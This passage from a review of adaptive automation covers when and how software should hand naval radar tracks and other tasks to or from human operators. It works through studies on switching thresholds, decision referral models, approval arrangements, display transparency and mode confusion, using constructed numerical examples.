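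Bouncing a task between the operator and the automation adds workload even if the operator does every task correctly. *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023) reports three experiments, each with 40 participants, in which workload stayed raised for a time after a task switched between manual and automatic control. A hand-off that lasts only a few seconds may therefore add more workload than it removes.

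Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, show mathematically why costs like this call for two thresholds. Let *d* be the expected future cost of leaving the machine in control minus the expected future cost with the person in control. A positive *d* favours the person. Let *H* and *A* be the costs of switching for the human and the machine, and *p* the probability that the person really does override the machine when an override is called for. In a simplified form with single numbers in place of their matrices, control passes to the machine when

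*d* ≤ −(*H* + *A*)

and the person overrides the machine when

*d* ≥ *H* ÷ *p*

If *H* = 4, *A* = 2 and *p* = 0.8, the person hands over control when the machine's advantage reaches 6 and takes it back when the person's own advantage reaches 5. Between those points, whoever has control keeps it. If switching carried no penalty, both limits would be zero, which is the single threshold. Under this rule, a less attentive person, with a lower *p*, needs a larger advantage before overriding is worthwhile.

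In a simulation of a small drone holding its height, this method had a lower total cost than leaving either party in control throughout. Banik and Hovakimyan have not yet calibrated *p* with real operators, and a navy would also have to estimate the switching costs. The result is a good argument for a gap between the limits, but it does not show how wide that gap should be on a ship.

### Rusnock's tests of when to start and stop

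Researchers have studied how to start adaptive automation much more than how to stop it. Rusnock found that most systems used the same rule for both, while a few left the automation on until the task ended or let the user switch it off. No earlier study had compared these methods.

She compared them in a computer simulation of an operator with two jobs: noticing when icons appeared, disappeared or moved on a map, and finding threats in video from a ground vehicle. The simulation predicted workload by adding up each job's demands on sight, thought, movement and other resources, plus a penalty when the jobs competed for them. Its predictions correlated at 0.93 with the average workload ratings of 150 people who had done the same jobs. When the predicted workload reached a limit, the automation took over the map job.

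Rusnock tested starting limits from 10 to 40, with the same limit for stopping. Results varied little between 10 and 24 or between 25 and 40, but there was a clear jump from 24 to 25. In one condition, average workload was 11.7 with a limit of 24 and 13.7 with a limit of 25. Because a small change in the limit can have a large effect at one point on the scale and almost none elsewhere, designers should test several nearby values and not assume that the effects of a limit of 30 are halfway between those of 20 and 40.

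She then fixed the starting limit at 24 and compared two ways of stopping. One switched the automation off as soon as workload fell below a chosen level. The other kept it on for a set time before checking whether workload was below 24. The table gives average workload in two of the six conditions.

| When the automation stops | Medium rate of map changes | High rate of video threats |
|---|---|---|
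| No automation at all | 14.3 | 20.6 |
| Workload below 24 | 11.6 | 16.5 |
| Workload below 10 | 11.5 | 16.0 |
| Workload below 5 | 9.7 | 13.1 |
| After at least 1 second | 8.9 | 13.0 |
| After at least 5 seconds | 6.8 | 11.7 |
| After at least 10 seconds | 6.2 | 11.3 |
| After at least 30 seconds | 5.0 | 10.5 |

Rusnock aimed for a workload between 1.5 and 7.5. Minimum times of five seconds or more met this target in every condition except the one with the most video threats, where the automation was helping with the wrong task. None of the stopping thresholds met it. Most of the benefit came within the first ten seconds.

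The longer times also reduced situation awareness, which Rusnock measured by how long the simulated operator watched the map and how many changes the operator identified. She concludes that a minimum time is better for reducing workload and a stopping threshold for preserving situation awareness. But both measures of awareness concern the job that the automation took over, so they were bound to fall as it did more of that job. They don't show whether the operator understood the wider situation less well.

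The minimum times also produced more automation overall, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stopping rule. The workload scores leave out the switching effort that Rowan found, so very short periods probably look better than they would be with real people. The times suit a job in which each change takes less than three seconds to handle. On a ship where identifying one track takes a minute, the software would need to keep it for longer than ten seconds. Rusnock suggests future research on combining a minimum time with a threshold.

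### Two limits and thirty-four tracks

This constructed example applies two limits to the track numbers from the student experiment. The formula for the operator's load is

load = tracks + 2 × difficult tracks

An easy track counts as 1 and a difficult one as 3. The load includes only the tracks the operator currently has. The system hands off tracks when the load is above 45 and hands them back when it is below 30. The weight of 2 and both limits are invented.

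| Scenario | Calculation | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Underload | 9 + 2 × 1 | 11 |
| Normal | 19 + 2 × 7 | 33 |
| Overload | 34 + 2 × 16 | 66 |

At a load of 11, the operator keeps all 19 tracks. At 33, no tracks move between the operator and the software, so who has which tracks depends on the earlier load. The operator still has all 19 if the load rose from 11. If it fell to 33 after an overload, the software keeps the tracks it took over earlier.

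When the load is 66, the software takes the easy tracks first, but taking all 18 only lowers the load to 48. It must also take at least one difficult track to reach 45, and a single new arrival would then push the load over the limit again. Lowering the load to 30 requires the software to take six difficult tracks in total, which leaves it with 24 tracks and the operator with ten, all difficult.

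Even with two limits, tracks can bounce between the operator and the software if the system returns too many at once. Suppose two of the operator's difficult tracks leave the area, so the load falls to 24 points. Returning all 24 of the software's tracks at once would add 36 points, and the resulting load of 60 would trigger another hand-off. The system should therefore calculate the resulting load before it returns any tracks. In this example, batches of up to 15 points are safe because each return starts with the load below 30, so the load stays below 45.

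Locked rows cause a harder problem because they can limit how far a hand-off lowers the load. Suppose the two extra points for each difficult track come from work that must stay with the operator, such as interpreting a pilot's reply. The software can then remove only one point per difficult track. Even if it takes over everything it is allowed to do on all 34 tracks, the load falls only to 32, so no hand-off to the software can bring it down to 30.

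The designer could accept a higher target, but that leaves less room for new arrivals. A second operator could take some of the difficult tracks, including the locked work. The commander could reduce the area in which the crew has to identify every track. The Dutch operators seem to have done this on their own without telling the system. If the decision were explicit, the rest of the team would at least know which tracks nobody is watching.

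Because the formula cannot detect fatigue, a designer could add reaction times and unreviewed differences between the pictures as triggers, with limits set for each role. Requiring both high load and falling performance would prevent some unnecessary hand-offs, but it would delay help for an operator who keeps performance up by working harder. One compromise is to require both signs when load is between 45 and 60, and to hand off on load alone above 60.

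## Calculating how many cases to refer to a person

The limits of 45 and 30 points in the 34-track example were not based on data, and a threshold trigger gives a designer no way to check such numbers. A designer can instead calculate, for each group of contacts, how many a person should take and which ones. The calculation needs the machine's chance of error on each contact and the rate at which the person's errors rise as they take more contacts. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) developed the method in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* and tried it on a simulated radar screen, with funding from Canada's Department of National Defence.

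### The referral model

The machine receives a batch of contacts, each either hostile or not. It first estimates the probability *p* that each contact is hostile, then either labels the contact itself or refers it to the person. The person looks at the referred contacts afresh and makes the final decision on them. The person's error rates depend on *w*, the number of contacts referred from that batch.

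Let *F* be the cost of calling a harmless contact hostile and *M* the cost of missing a hostile one. If correct labels cost nothing, a machine that keeps a contact picks the cheaper label, so its expected cost is

machine cost = the smaller of (1 − *p*) × *F* and *p* × *M*

If it refers the contact, the expected cost is

person cost = *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*(*w*) × *F* + *p* × *m*(*w*) × *M*

where *r* is the cost of making a referral, and *f*(*w*) and *m*(*w*) are the person's rates of false alarms and misses at that load. The objective is to minimise the machine cost of all the contacts it keeps plus the person cost of all those it refers. A separate comparison for each contact won't achieve this, because one more referral raises the error rates on every contact the person already has.

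The algorithm uses a referral index, which is the machine cost minus the person cost for a contact, or the saving from referring it. For each permitted load *w*, it calculates every contact's index at that load and adds up the *w* highest. It then chooses the load with the largest total. Kaza and colleagues prove that this gives the lowest expected cost. The algorithm is also quick, because a batch of 20 contacts has over a million possible sets of referrals but only 21 possible loads.

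The proof assumes that contacts are independent of one another, so it does not cover cases such as four aircraft flying in formation. It also assumes that the person judges each contact without seeing the machine's assessment or inferring anything from the fact that the contact was referred. The person's error rates must be known and depend only on the current load. Finally, given a contact's true identity, the machine's evidence and the person's must be independent. Jamming could easily violate this last assumption, because contacts that are hard for the machine to identify would then tend to be hard for the person too.

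The calculation also requires the whole batch to be present at the start. On the example ship, waiting two minutes to collect a batch would let an aircraft flying at 480 knots come 16 nautical miles closer.

### Two batches of six

In this constructed example, all errors cost the same and referrals are free, so the objective is simply the expected number of errors. The person's error rate per case is 0.05 with one referral, then 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.35 with two to six. The machine's chances of error on the six cases are:

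- Batch A: 0.45, 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.02
- Batch B: 0.40, 0.10, 0.05, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01

With three referrals from batch A, the person takes the three hardest cases and is expected to make 3 × 0.12 = 0.36 errors. The machine keeps the other three and is expected to make 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.22 errors, for a total of 0.58.

| Cases referred | Person's expected errors | Total, batch A | Total, batch B | Both batches |
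|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.37 | 0.62 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.97 | **0.27** | 1.24 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.28 | **0.96** |
| 3 | 0.36 | **0.58** | 0.43 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 6 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 4.20 |

The best choice is to refer three cases from A and one from B, which gives 0.58 + 0.27 = 0.85 expected errors. The best constant number is two from each, which gives 0.96.

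Referring the second case in batch B would increase the total expected errors because it adds to the person's load. The machine has a 0.10 chance of error on that case, and a person with two cases has a 0.08 chance of error on each, so a comparison on that case alone would favor referral. But the second referral also makes the person more likely to err on the first case. The person's expected errors rise from 0.05 to 0.16, an increase of 0.11, while the machine's fall by 0.10.

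### Two ways to keep the number constant

Kaza and colleagues compare their optimal policy with two baselines. Blind allocation sets the number of referrals in advance from average error rates and picks that many contacts at random. Static allocation also refers a constant number, but chooses the contacts with the highest indices in each batch. "Static" describes the number of referrals, since the choice of contacts changes with every batch.

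None of the three policies is adaptive in the strict sense, because even the optimal one predicts errors from the same curve for everybody.

In the example, blind allocation would also refer two cases per batch, with 1.65 expected errors. Choosing the right two cases reduces this to 0.96, and letting the number of cases vary reduces it further to 0.85. Most of the reduction therefore comes from choosing which cases to refer.

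The simulations support the same conclusion more strongly. Kaza and colleagues generated 25 settings with different costs and different quality of evidence, and ran 2,000 batches of 20 contacts in each. The optimal policy cost at least 15 per cent less than blind allocation in every setting, but almost the same as static allocation. *Decision Referrals in Human-Automation Teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2021), which used the first version of their model, reported the same pattern, with costs about 17 per cent lower than under blind allocation.

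They attribute the near-tie to the small variation in the optimal load. Every simulated batch came from the same source, so the best number of cases to refer hardly changed. Batches A and B differ by design, and a quiet watch and a saturated one might differ even more. A designer can easily check how much the best number varies by running the algorithm on recorded traffic. If it is nearly always seven or eight, a constant seven will do, and the operator gets a steady load.

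### What the experiments with people tested

The first of two experiments measured the human error curve. Participants clicked on moving dots, which represented contacts, to see details such as speed, altitude and response to an identification request, then used a decision tree to label each one. They did 24 two-minute rounds, each with 6, 9, 12 or 15 contacts. Someone who followed the tree perfectly would identify 87 per cent of hostile contacts and wrongly label 4.6 per cent of the others as hostile.

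A very simple model matches the results to within 0.1. In it, a person takes 12 seconds per contact and so finishes ten in a round, and the system labels the rest at random with roughly even odds. With 15 contacts, the model gives a 75 per cent detection rate and 20 per cent false alarms, slightly worse than the machine's own 81 and 18 per cent. Much of the rise in "human error" therefore seems to come from running out of time. On a ship, an unfinished track would normally stay "unknown", which has different consequences from a random label.

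The curve is also based only on the quicker participants, because Kaza and colleagues excluded the 10 of 28 people who completed less than 55 per cent of the contacts.

In the second experiment, 14 different people with valid data worked through 12 batches of 30 contacts under both the optimal and the blind policy. A miss cost 12 points and a false alarm 8. The optimal policy had a clearly lower average cost (*t* = 25.61, with 13 degrees of freedom). A further "worst-case" test provides little extra evidence because, as described, it favours the optimal policy by adding a standard deviation to the blind policy's cost and subtracting one from the optimal policy's cost.

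The two policies gave people similar amounts of work. Blind allocation referred seven contacts every time, or 84 in all, and the optimal policy referred between 70 and 100. The improvement therefore came mainly from the choice of which contacts to refer. Every batch contained five contacts from each of the six branches of the machine's decision tree, so the best number to refer was unlikely to vary much between batches.

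Kaza and colleagues never tested static allocation with people. They note that finding the best constant number of referrals outside a simulation requires a large set of sample batches. Their experiment is good evidence for using the index to choose which cases to refer, but it provides no evidence for varying the number of referrals, because that would require a comparison with a well-tuned constant number.

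### Overconfident machines and unequal costs

The index's accuracy depends on how well calibrated the machine's probabilities are. A well-calibrated machine is wrong, for example, on about 10 per cent of the cases to which it assigns a 10 per cent chance of error. In the second experiment, the probabilities came from how often contacts reached each branch of the machine's tree, so calibration was not much of a problem. A classifier at sea may encounter aircraft unlike any in its training data, and its probabilities may then be poorly calibrated.

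Suppose the machine in the six-case example reports half its true chance of error on every case. The order of the cases doesn't change, but the algorithm now refers only two cases from batch A and still refers one from B. The expected errors rise from 0.85 to 0.95, compared with 0.96 for a policy that always refers two cases per batch. The overconfidence removes nearly all the benefit of varying the number, but doesn't affect the constant policy, which depends only on the order of the cases.

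Overconfidence about one case does more damage. If the machine reports a 0.05 chance of error for a case in batch A when the true chance is 0.40, neither policy will refer that case, and every such batch will have 0.35 more expected errors than calculated.

Unequal costs don't break the general model, which includes them, but they do break the shortcut of referring whatever the machine is least sure about. Kaza and colleagues showed in 2021 that the shortcut is correct under certain conditions: both kinds of error cost the same, hostile and harmless contacts are equally common, and the person makes the best possible use of the evidence. The machine should then refer the contacts with probabilities nearest to 50 per cent. More generally, if correct labels cost nothing, the index peaks at

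*p* = *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

With the costs in the experiment, that is 8 ÷ 20, or 40 per cent. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, it is about 9 per cent.

Suppose that ten-to-one ratio applies and the person is wrong 5 per cent of the time in either direction. Referring a contact with a 9 per cent chance of being hostile saves 0.81 cost units, where one unit is the cost of a false alarm. Referring one with a 50 per cent chance saves only 0.23, because the machine would call it hostile anyway as a precaution. The ratio therefore determines which contacts go to a person, and the commander should set it before the mission.

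### When the last batch still matters

Kaza and colleagues let people rest between rounds of their experiments to keep fatigue from affecting the results. On a long watch, a heavy batch of cases may leave the operator slower and less accurate on the next batch.

Suppose two batches like A arrive in succession. If the person takes three or more cases from the first, they make errors in the second at the rate they normally would with one more case. An algorithm that ignores this effect refers three cases each time, for 0.58 + 0.82 = 1.40 expected errors. Referring two each time gives 1.36. The best plan is to refer two and then three, which gives 1.26, but finding it requires considering the second batch when choosing how many cases to refer from the first.

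*Fatigue and task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification*, by Seraj, Le Ny and Mahajan, extends the model by making the person's accuracy depend on current load and on fatigue from past loads. The machine's choice then becomes a Markov decision process, a standard way to plan a series of decisions when each one affects the situation for the next.

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name "learning to defer", in which a system learns both to classify cases and to recognise which ones to pass to an expert. They usually assume that the expert is equally good all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. In their simulation, a person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls as referred cases add up. The system counts those cases and plans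 its referrals to keep the person's total work between a lower and an upper limit.

It outperformed methods that assume constant human accuracy on all four sets of images, at every division of the work that Zhang and colleagues tested. But the people were simulated, and their accuracy depended on the same count that the system kept. They also never recovered during a session, whereas a real operator may recover during ten quiet minutes. The results show that planning for fatigue helps when fatigue follows a known kind of curve.

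*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) bases referrals on the expert's recent record instead of a count of cases. It cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7 per cent of healthy patients in the early morning and 71.7 per cent in the late morning. The paper's system adjusts its referrals according to whether the expert's last checked answer was right, which makes it adaptive in the strict sense. It did better than standard methods with simulated experts, some of whom followed accuracy curves from real image annotators.

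The system learns about the expert only from the cases it refers. If it refers fewer cases after the expert makes several mistakes, it also gets less evidence of whether the expert has recovered. The system also needs feedback on which answers were correct, but a command team may not learn a contact's true identity for hours, if ever. Mou and colleagues therefore test late, wrong and missing feedback.

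Varying the load may itself tire people, which is one of Kaza and colleagues' reasons for considering constant numbers. A compromise is to change the load gradually. *Adaptive Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams for Independent and Homogeneous Tasks* (Mina, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that does this for teams of people and patrolling robots. At each update, the system calculates a new share of the work for each robot and its operators, then moves only part of the way towards it.

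### Cases a person must decide

The algorithm can keep any case, but law or doctrine may not allow that. On the example ship, only an officer may confirm a track as hostile. Similarly, in civilian law, Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes a 2025 Virginia law that bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without human involvement.

Cases that the rules reserve for a person use up that person's capacity even if the machine is almost certain of the answer. Suppose the rules reserve the two easiest cases in batch A, where the machine's chances of error are 0.05 and 0.02. If the system adds them to the three it would have referred anyway, the person has five cases and the expected number of errors is 1.55. If the system counts the reserved cases first, its best choice is to add only the hardest of the other cases, which lowers the expected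 number of errors to 1.21.

That is still 0.63 more than without the rule. The rule may be worth this increase because it is meant to keep a person answerable for the decision, but the designer should include the increase in the calculation. A small change to the algorithm implements the rule by putting the reserved cases in every set of referrals and ranking only the rest.

### From single cases to whole functions

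The referral model divides many copies of one task, whereas Byeon, Choi and Hwang (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Optimal Adaptive Function Allocation*, optimise the division of different functions across a team. They list every possible allocation, simulate the work over time under those allocations, and choose the best one for each situation. A situation includes physical conditions, the available information and the person's mental workload. They measure task performance, workload and coherency, which broadly means that the functions given to each party belong together.

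This approach can represent things the referral model leaves out, such as one task waiting for another, but it needs much more information about the person. Kaza and colleagues' method needs two measured error curves, while Byeon and colleagues' method needs a working model of how the person does the whole job. Their demonstration, with a fleet of drones delivering supplies after a disaster, used such a model rather than a real operator. It therefore shows that the method can produce an allocation, but not that a real operator would do better with it. The resulting allocation also depends on the weight the designer gives each measure, as the ranking of automations did in the priority matrix.

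*A Computational Framework for Optimal Adaptive Function Allocation* has had little visible influence so far. In late 2025, a library record showed one citing article in Web of Science. Work on referrals has moved faster, perhaps because its models are small enough to test on standard image sets. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reviewed allocation methods since 1983 for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* and found that many were still qualitative and descriptive. They propose more work with simulators and large language models.

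Some of the missing evidence could come from testbeds like STAR-SKY, which *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* presents with data from a pilot study. STAR-SKY is for studying how task allocations should change with factors such as workload, fatigue and trust. The example ship would suit such a testbed because it has few enough allocations to try with real operators. Only three of the eleven tasks in its table ever switch between a person and the software: classification, identification and the standard radio warning. That gives eight possible allocations, compared with 2,048 if all eleven tasks could switch.

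## Who approves a hand-off and what the operator is shown

In the example table, identification passes to the software when workload is high, but no entry shows whether the software may make that switch without asking. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) classify adaptive systems by how they change their behaviour and by what triggers the change. Approval has to be specified separately, because the same trigger can cause the software to switch, announce a switch or only suggest one. The table therefore needs a tenth entry, showing who approves the hand-off, in each row whose task can be handed off.

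### Four ways to approve a hand-off

| Arrangement | When the trigger fires | If the operator does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| The machine switches by itself | The software takes the tracks and informs the operator | The tracks move |
| The machine switches unless vetoed | The software announces the switch and waits for a set time | The tracks move when the time runs out |
| The machine asks first | The software proposes the switch | The tracks stay |
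| The machine waits for the operator | Nothing happens until the operator starts a hand-off | The tracks stay |

On the ten-level scale that Gao and colleagues reproduce, a hand-off that the software makes on its own resembles level 7, one that it makes unless the operator vetoes it resembles level 6, and one that needs the operator's approval resembles level 5. Here the level applies to the hand-off rather than the task. For example, software might need the operator's approval to take over identification but then label every track without further approval.

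Asking first falls between adaptive and adaptable allocation, because the machine picks the moment and the operator makes the change.

The right-hand column matters most on a busy watch, when the operator is least likely to respond. If the software asks first, an operator who is too busy to answer gets no help. A veto period avoids that, but the operator may not notice the announcement in time. The warfare officer in the Dutch recordings averaged more than 30 seconds per signal, so a 30-second veto period could easily end before such an officer had read the announcement. The officer's silence would then count as approval of a hand-off the officer didn't know about, as with the expiring veto timer for escalatory actions.

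That may be acceptable when a reversible task, such as labelling, passes to the software, but it is much riskier when a track returns to a person. The software should keep working on the track until the operator acknowledges it, because otherwise the table lists a holder who doesn't know about the job. If a failure prevents this, the alert should also go to a second person.

A designer can choose a different arrangement for each row. Vogl points out that changing a display, moving a monitoring duty and transferring control differ in how easy they are to reverse and how disruptive they are. For example, the software could declutter the operator's display by itself but ask before taking over a radio call.

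### Predictability against extra work

*Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) describes the trade-off in choosing whether the machine or the operator starts a change. If the machine does, the operator has less to do but is less able to predict the system's behaviour. An operator who starts the change isn't surprised by it, but has to notice the need for help, choose which tasks to hand over and make the switch on top of existing work.

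A simple formula shows when asking is worth the operator's time:

time saved per request = *a* × (*t* − *s*) − *q*

Here *t* is how long the task would take the operator, *s* is how long the operator needs to catch up afterwards, *q* is the time to read and answer the request, and *a* is the share of requests the operator accepts. Suppose identifying a track takes 60 seconds, catching up takes 20 and answering takes 5. If the operator accepts half of the requests, each one saves 15 seconds on average. For a classification that takes 10 seconds, with 5 seconds to catch up, a request saves no time even if the operator always accepts. A single request covering ten such tracks would save 45 seconds if accepted.

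These figures leave out the interruption itself and the switching costs that *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2013) identifies as the main problem with cycling tasks between people and machines. Frequent proposals can also be harmful. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes an experiment by Cummings and colleagues that varied how often an automated planner revised its plans for a group of uninhabited vehicles. Rapid revisions could overload the operator and worsen the whole system's performance.

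Sauer and colleagues tested who should change the automation in two experiments on a simulated industrial process. In the 2012 experiment, 36 people trained for three hours and then worked for four, partly in loud noise. One group controlled the automation themselves. For another, preset events changed it. Sauer and colleagues call this adaptive, but the trigger was fixed. For the last group, the automation changed in response to their performance.

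None of the three modes clearly produced better performance. People who controlled the automation themselves reported more self-confidence and managed the system more actively. Those with the performance trigger reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups. From this experiment, designers have little reason to expect better results from operator control, but some reason to worry about how a performance trigger feels to the person being measured.

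The related experiment, with 60 people, compared three ways for operators to set the automation: choosing freely, choosing after a prompt, and having to choose. All three reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people chose more automation when it was noisy. Having to choose was slightly better than the other two. These operators could recognise that they needed more help, but noise is easier to notice than a growing queue of tracks.

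### Calling a play

Miller and Parasuraman propose delegation, modelled on how people instruct subordinates, to reduce the work involved in changes that the operator starts. The operator and the software share a model that divides each task into subtasks, so the operator can delegate a whole task or part of it. Their prototype for planning missions with uninhabited aircraft is based on a sports team's playbook. Each play is a prepared package of tasks that the operator can start with a single command.

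On the example ship, a play called "busy air lane" could tell the software to classify and identify every aircraft flying steadily along a lane, leave formations to the operator, and return tracks three at a time after 15 minutes. Starting the play takes one key press, whereas assigning both tasks separately for 18 tracks would take 36. The operator could also add an exception, such as "not the helicopters". Detailed instructions take longer to give, but the operator then knows better what the software will do.

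In *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013) argue that delegation to automation should aim for all the flexibility that a human supervisor has. A fixed menu of plays is less flexible than that. Calhoun and colleagues built an interface that let pilots switch between four control modes, from manual control to plays. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* reports that the approach looked promising for one person supervising several aircraft, but that participants wanted to use more than one mode in a single task.

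Like fixed triggers, plays only cover situations that somebody foresaw. They also depend on the operator noticing the overload. A designer can fix the second problem by having a workload trigger propose a play. The operator then answers one familiar question instead of ten new ones, and already knows which tracks the software will take and how it will hand them back.

### Forced and voluntary hand-offs in Army aviators

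*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory report completed in November 2025, compares automation that switches on its own with automation that asks the operator first. The study tested 24 Army aviators, who had about 2,590 flight hours on average, on a desktop program called a multitask battery. They did four tasks at once. They responded to warning lights, followed radio instructions for their own callsign, kept a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and kept two fuel tanks near a set level.

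The program estimated workload from a model of 192 combinations of these jobs. When the estimate passed an upper limit, the program picked the job whose automation would help most. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, a job went back to the aviator. Vogl and colleagues call this "pseudo-adaptive" because the estimate came from the jobs in progress rather than the aviator's body or performance.

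Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of two hand-off methods and two displays. With forced hand-offs, the program transferred the job, and the aviator could not refuse or reverse the transfer. With voluntary hand-offs, a switch on the screen turned red to suggest automating a job or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided. The opaque display showed only these switches. The transparent display added a panel that showed the estimated workload and the limits, and gave the aviator some control over how the program made its choices.

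Vogl and colleagues combined several measures into a single score for each of workload, situation awareness and trust. The table gives η², the share of the variation that the effect explains, excluding variation from stable differences between people.

| Outcome | Display | Hand-off method | Interaction of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.35 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.29 |
| Situation awareness | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
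| Trust | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.34 | 0.10 (not significant) |

They conclude that voluntary hand-offs improved comprehension and trust calibration, and that transparent displays raised workload. They recommend voluntary hand-offs and opaque displays as the default in flight, with explanations given in training or on request. They would reserve forced hand-offs for emergencies and give the pilot a clear reason and a quick way to take back control.

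The individual averages support the advice on hand-offs better than the advice on displays.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload questionnaire (lower is easier) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
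| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Share of gaze on the fuel job while automated (%) | 18.0 | 12.4 | 33.3 | 13.6 |

With voluntary hand-offs, aviators understood the situation better and did much better on the radio job. But one of the comprehension questions asked which jobs had been automated in the previous round, and aviators who had chosen the hand-offs themselves would find that easier to remember. They perceived the immediate situation slightly better with forced hand-offs.

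The evidence on trust comes mainly from where aviators looked. The share of their gaze on the automated fuel job was about half as large when they had approved the hand-off, but their answers to the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. Vogl and colleagues treat less checking as a sign of better-calibrated trust. It could equally be over-reliance, because the software was set to score only about 80 per cent on that job. Calibrated trust rises and falls with reliability, but the experiment kept reliability constant, so it could not test whether trust changed with it.

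A more basic problem is that the workload result may be backwards. Multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score were the two individual measures that differed significantly between displays, and both were better on average with the transparent display. Vogl and colleagues reversed the signs of these scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, and they may then have interpreted them as if they hadn't. The combined score doesn't show which display had the higher workload, because it comes from principal components analysis, which merges related measures into new ones whose signs are arbitrary. The workload questionnaire showed no difference between the displays. Projection was also much better with the transparent display, although the report's text describes the opposite. Comprehension was the clearest loss, falling from about 0.78 to 0.70.

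Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and had few mid-career aviators, that they tested only the extremes of each design choice, and that trust may take longer to develop. They also want tests in more realistic simulators and in aircraft, because a desktop program lacks the stress and motion of flight.

The main limitation for a command team is that nobody in the experiment had to identify a track or decide whether to engage one. The experiment also had no static condition, so it can't show whether either kind of hand-off was better than leaving each job with the same person or system throughout. Because aviators could not undo a forced hand-off, the results don't show how well automatic hand-offs would work if the operator had a button for taking the job back.

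### When an explanation helps

Other research is more favourable to transparency. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), participants chose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each mission, with advice from software that was right 80 per cent of the time. The low-transparency display showed how much weight the software gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The high-transparency display also showed its calculation for each vehicle. If the software had overlooked rain on the route, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so a careful participant could spot the error.

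In these two experiments, more transparency made decisions faster but no more accurate. However, the researchers' pooled analysis of their work with this task found better accuracy, lower perceived workload and higher trust with more transparency. They also let participants choose the level of transparency for each mission. Participants chose the fuller display on 41 per cent of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but the stakes of the mission did not affect their choice. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate.

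The apparent conflict with the Army study comes partly from the measures. Tatasciore and colleagues' pooled result is for self-rated workload, and the Army aviators' ratings barely differed between displays. The Army study did not find a benefit on that measure, which is weaker evidence than finding harm.

The displays also explained different things. Tatasciore and colleagues' graph helped participants make the decision at hand, while the Army panel gave the program's reason for moving a job, which did not help the aviators keep the fuel tanks level. The tasks differed too. Participants in the vehicle experiments made one decision at a time, while the aviators had to divide their visual attention among four jobs. No experiment here varied the display and the task separately, so it is uncertain how much each contributed.

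A reasonable design for the ship would show the evidence for a label when the operator opens that track, and show the workload estimate only on request. *Delegation and transparency* (Miller, 2014) makes the related argument that people cannot follow everything automation does and still save effort, so what they delegated should determine what the automation reports. For example, after calling the "busy air lane" play, the operator doesn't need a message for each airliner the software labels as expected, but does need one when an aircraft leaves the lane.

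### Mode confusion and the hand-off message

Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes the system is in one mode but it is in another. With hand-offs, this usually means being wrong about who has a task. Suppose the software hands two tracks back while the operator is on a 90-second radio call. The operator still thinks the software has them, so nobody is watching either track. At 480 knots, each aircraft flies 12 nautical miles in that time. The opposite mistake is less dangerous but wastes time, as when the operator radios an aircraft that the software has just warned.

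All four approval arrangements can cause this. Even an operator who approved a hand-off may forget it ten minutes later. The display should therefore mark the current holder on every track, and a message should report each change. A useful message answers these questions:

| Question | Example for a hand-off to the software |
|---|---|
| What moved, and who has it now? | Software is identifying tracks 14 to 18 |
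| Why? | Your estimated workload is high |
| What is unfinished? | Track 16 has not answered a radio call made 40 seconds ago |
| What must the operator still do? | Interpret any reply from track 16 |
| When will it return? | In batches, after two minutes of low workload |
| How can the operator reverse it? | Select a track and press "take" |

An operator can't read all this for every track on a busy watch. The display should immediately show the holder, the unfinished work and the operator's remaining duty, and can show the rest when the operator presses a key. For a request, it must also immediately show how to refuse and what will happen if nobody answers.

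When a track returns, the message should give the time left before someone has to act, along with the usual summary of changed labels and evidence. A message that said only "Track 16 returned" would leave the operator to look up these details.

### When the software decides whether to ask

So far, the designer has decided in advance when the software must involve a person. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) argues that agents built on large language models can take over that decision. Such an agent uses the model to interpret ordinary language, plan its steps, operate other tools and check the results. "Kill chain" is a military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it.

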